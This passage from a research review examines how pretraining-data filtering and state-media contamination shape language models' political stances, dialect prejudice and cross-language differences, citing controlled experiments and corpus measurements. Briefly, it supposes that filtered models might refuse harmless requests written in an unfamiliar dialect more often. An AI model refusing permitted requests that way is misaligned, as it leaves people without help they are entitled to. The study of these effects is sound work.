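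Rathi and Radford argue that this does not contradict the toxicity experiments. A model that has never trained on medical tokens can recognise a health question by its unfamiliar words. Toxic sentences often consist of ordinary words, so to recognise them a model must have trained on examples of people using those words to insult or threaten. As evidence, their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease.

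The experiment also shows that some effects of filtering are hard to reverse. The pair tried to restore medical ability by training the models on medical text. The largest token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much text as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a treatment meant to remove that knowledge. Ordinary chatbot tuning contains far less text on any one subject, so it would probably restore little.

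A filter that removes nearly all text in a dialect might have a similar effect, because the dialect's own words would be unfamiliar to the model. A model that had learned to refuse some requests might then refuse harmless ones in that dialect more often. The medical experiment makes this plausible, but it did not include dialects.

### State media in Chinese training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence on political views. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for the same text.

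The team compared documents by the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences, which is 0 when two documents share no sequences and 1 when they contain the same ones in the same proportions. They counted a score of 0.2 as a match because a web page often surrounds a copied article with other text. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of official sites would miss most of them.

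To measure the effect on a model, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen relatively little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 Chinese documents:

- scripted news;
- other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates;
- random CulturaX pages that belonged to neither group.

Each version then went through the same standard tuning in English. The team asked 144 questions in Chinese about China and compared the answers with those of the model without the extra Chinese text.

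After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Training on the other two collections also made answers more favourable, but by less. When the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that it is a democracy.

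This controlled experiment supports the second and third premises, since the effect was still present after tuning. But it probably overstates the effect in ordinary training, because it trained the model on the scripted articles in one concentrated batch, while in CulturaX they are scattered among many other pages. The tuning was also in English and had no political aim. A developer who tuned a model on balanced political answers in Chinese might remove much of the effect. The 80% rate measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

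### Whether quality filters favour official text

The experiment added state media to a model's training text. Filtering would have a similar effect if it kept official text more often than other political writing. There is good reason to expect this, since official news has complete sentences, standard grammar and little slang, which should help it pass rules and classifiers that favour formal prose. For example, the copy of GPT-3's filter in the school newspaper study penalised personal writing but not unreliable news.

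Even a moderate difference in how often a filter keeps two kinds of page could change the mix a lot. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages about Chinese politics, of which 100 copy state media and 900 are independent or informal. If a filter keeps 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, 130 pages remain, and 40 of them copy state media. Their share rises from 10% to 31%.

Deduplication could work in the opposite direction, because many sites publish the same official article, but it catches only close copies. Under FineWeb's settings, two pages that share a fifth of their five-word sequences have about a one in 28,000 chance of being flagged as duplicates, so nearly all pages that quote part of such an article would stay in the dataset.

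The 1.64% figure describes CulturaX after cleaning, so it cannot show whether the filters favour state media. A direct test would be to run the same matching program on the Chinese pages that FineWeb2's filters kept and on those they removed. Comparing only pages that mention the same leaders would reduce the influence of subject matter. If the kept pages had a clearly higher match rate, the filters would be favouring state media.

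Developers can also favour official text through their choice of sources. In *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, the translator David Cowhig (2026) interprets the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a curated collection, as an example of this. His title expresses a judgement about the collection's purpose, and confirming it would require a count of the contents.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

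If Chinese training text makes a model more favourable to the Chinese government, the effect should be stronger when people use the model in Chinese. Waight and colleagues tested this on commercial models. Nine research assistants read pairs of unlabelled GPT-3.5 answers, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China and about half of those about other subjects.

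The team also studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing, a member of the team, later repeated the test on newer models and 38 countries and reported a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this gap in favourability.

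These comparisons are correlational. Ordinary people in different countries may also write about their governments differently, and a company may tune its model more carefully in English. Company-specific tuning would be a less likely cause if models from many companies showed a similar shift. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports such a shift in models that process both images and text. Their answers reflected the Chinese state's framing 15.98% of the time after Chinese prompts and 5.85% after English ones, and the effect of language was nearly constant across model families. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese (3.38% compared with 4.87%), so counting only refusals would have missed the difference.

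Other results suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was more biased on Taiwan's sovereignty in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what one would expect from the mix of training text. One possible explanation, which the paper calls speculative, is that DeepSeek was deliberately tuned for foreign readers. Messing found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favoured China in both languages.

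Chinese models also differ from one another. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked in English whether China violates human rights. Chinese developers can all draw on the same public web, so such differences suggest that a company's own data and tuning can affect a model's answers more than the general mix of web text does.

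*Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) found that, for prompts in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 gave about 1.5 times as many answers containing Chinese propaganda as OpenAI's o3-mini-high. There was no such gap in English. For prompts in traditional characters, the counts were only 29 and 19 out of about 1,200 answers each, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Political views in English training text

In 2023, Feng and colleagues continued the training of small language models on politically slanted English news and forum posts, and the models' answers moved towards the slant of the text. The experiment was controlled, but the researchers chose the slanted text on purpose, so the result does not show how far an ordinary filter would move a model.

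Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the actual training text of three families of mainly English models. For each of eight policy issues, they calculated

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

so 60 supporting and 40 opposing documents give a stance of 0.2. They measured the models' own stances from their answers to 239 policy statements. On average, the stances of a model and its training text had a correlation of 0.88.

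This is weak evidence that each model learned its views from its own text, because the pretraining corpora also resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's answers would probably correlate almost as well with another model's text. The average is also based on only eight issues per model.

The corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied came from different pipelines, yet all favoured the same side on every issue. They conclude that curation has little effect on the overall political direction of English text. It may affect the strength of a stance, since the two least curated corpora differed from the others on foreign and economic policy. Researchers would need to compare the same corpus before and after filtering to isolate a filter's effect.

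The study also found that the base version of Olmo 3 already leaned left, as the tuned versions did. But the text used for supervised fine-tuning leaned left too, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in the main pretraining text. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a model's views would persist after tuning on right-leaning text.

### Prejudice against dialect speakers

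A model can also treat people differently because of how they write. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American Language (AAL) and in standard American English and asked them to judge the writers. The models associated AAL with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and they convicted its speakers more often in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback reduced openly racist statements but not this hidden prejudice.

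The last finding supports the premise that tuning leaves some effects of pretraining intact. It does not show that filters caused the prejudice, because the experiment did not compare models trained on differently filtered text. A model could learn the same associations from unfiltered text in which people mock or stereotype AAL speakers.

Filtering could make the problem worse by removing ordinary writing in the dialect, so that the imitations and stereotypes readers found in C4 make up a larger share of what remains. It could also help if the removed pages contained more stereotypes than the remaining ones.

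C4 is available both with and without its word list applied, so researchers could test this by training one model on each version, using the same number of tokens, and giving both models the test by Hofmann and colleagues. If the model trained on the filtered version showed more prejudice, the word list would be a likely cause. Researchers could then tune both models in the same way and repeat the test to see whether the difference lasted.

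### Measuring values in different languages

Many researchers measure a model's values by giving it questions from surveys of people. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how reliable this is. They asked 12 models ten questions on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust, and used the answers to place the models on a map with 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, landed on the side of the map that emphasises self-expression. This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that Chinese training text gives a model Chinese values, though Chinese models also learn from a lot of English text.

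The exact positions were much less reliable. For each model and question, the pair calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between random seeds + variation between wordings) / variation between models

with each variation measured as a standard deviation. If a model's answers vary by 0.3 between seeds and 0.9 between wordings, and the models' average answers differ by 1.0, the ratio is 1.2. It was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question, or 42%. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.41 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gap between some countries.

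A high ratio means a single answer is a poor measure of a model's values, but averaging can help. If answers vary by 0.9 between wordings, the average of 30 independent wordings would vary by only about 0.16. In practice, the wordings share many words, so the improvement would be smaller. The ratio's denominator measures how much the models' values differ, so the ratio can also be high because the models have similar values.

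Tuning may reduce the differences that such surveys try to detect. The full title of *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a study based on the World Values Survey, attributes a loss of variation between cultures to later tuning. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) argues that tuning is a more plausible source of a model's values than pretraining text, because developers are unlikely to have deliberately manipulated web text on a large scale. This argument does not account for filters, which can change the mix of text unintentionally.

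Judging by that study's figures, the choice of model can matter more than the language of the prompt. On a measure of how much a culture values the long term, Llama scored 1.09 in English and 1.18 in Chinese, while GPT scored 0.18 and 0.64. These are again comparisons of finished models, so they cannot separate the effects of pretraining text from those of tuning.

*UberWeb* (2026) trained pairs of bilingual models on the same curated English text. One model in each pair also trained on curated text in another language, and the other trained on uncurated text in that language. Curating the non-English text improved English benchmark scores for 12 of 13 languages, with an average relative gain of 1.2%. The comparison measured knowledge and reasoning, but researchers could also test the same pairs on questions about values and politics.

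Researchers could ask each pair the same questions in both languages, with many wordings, and include harmless requests to measure refusals. Testing the models before tuning would show whether filtering had changed their answers, and testing them again after identical tuning would show how much of the change remained. Researchers would also need to train several copies of each model with different random seeds, because a difference between two models could otherwise come from chance in training, which rewording the questions would not reveal.
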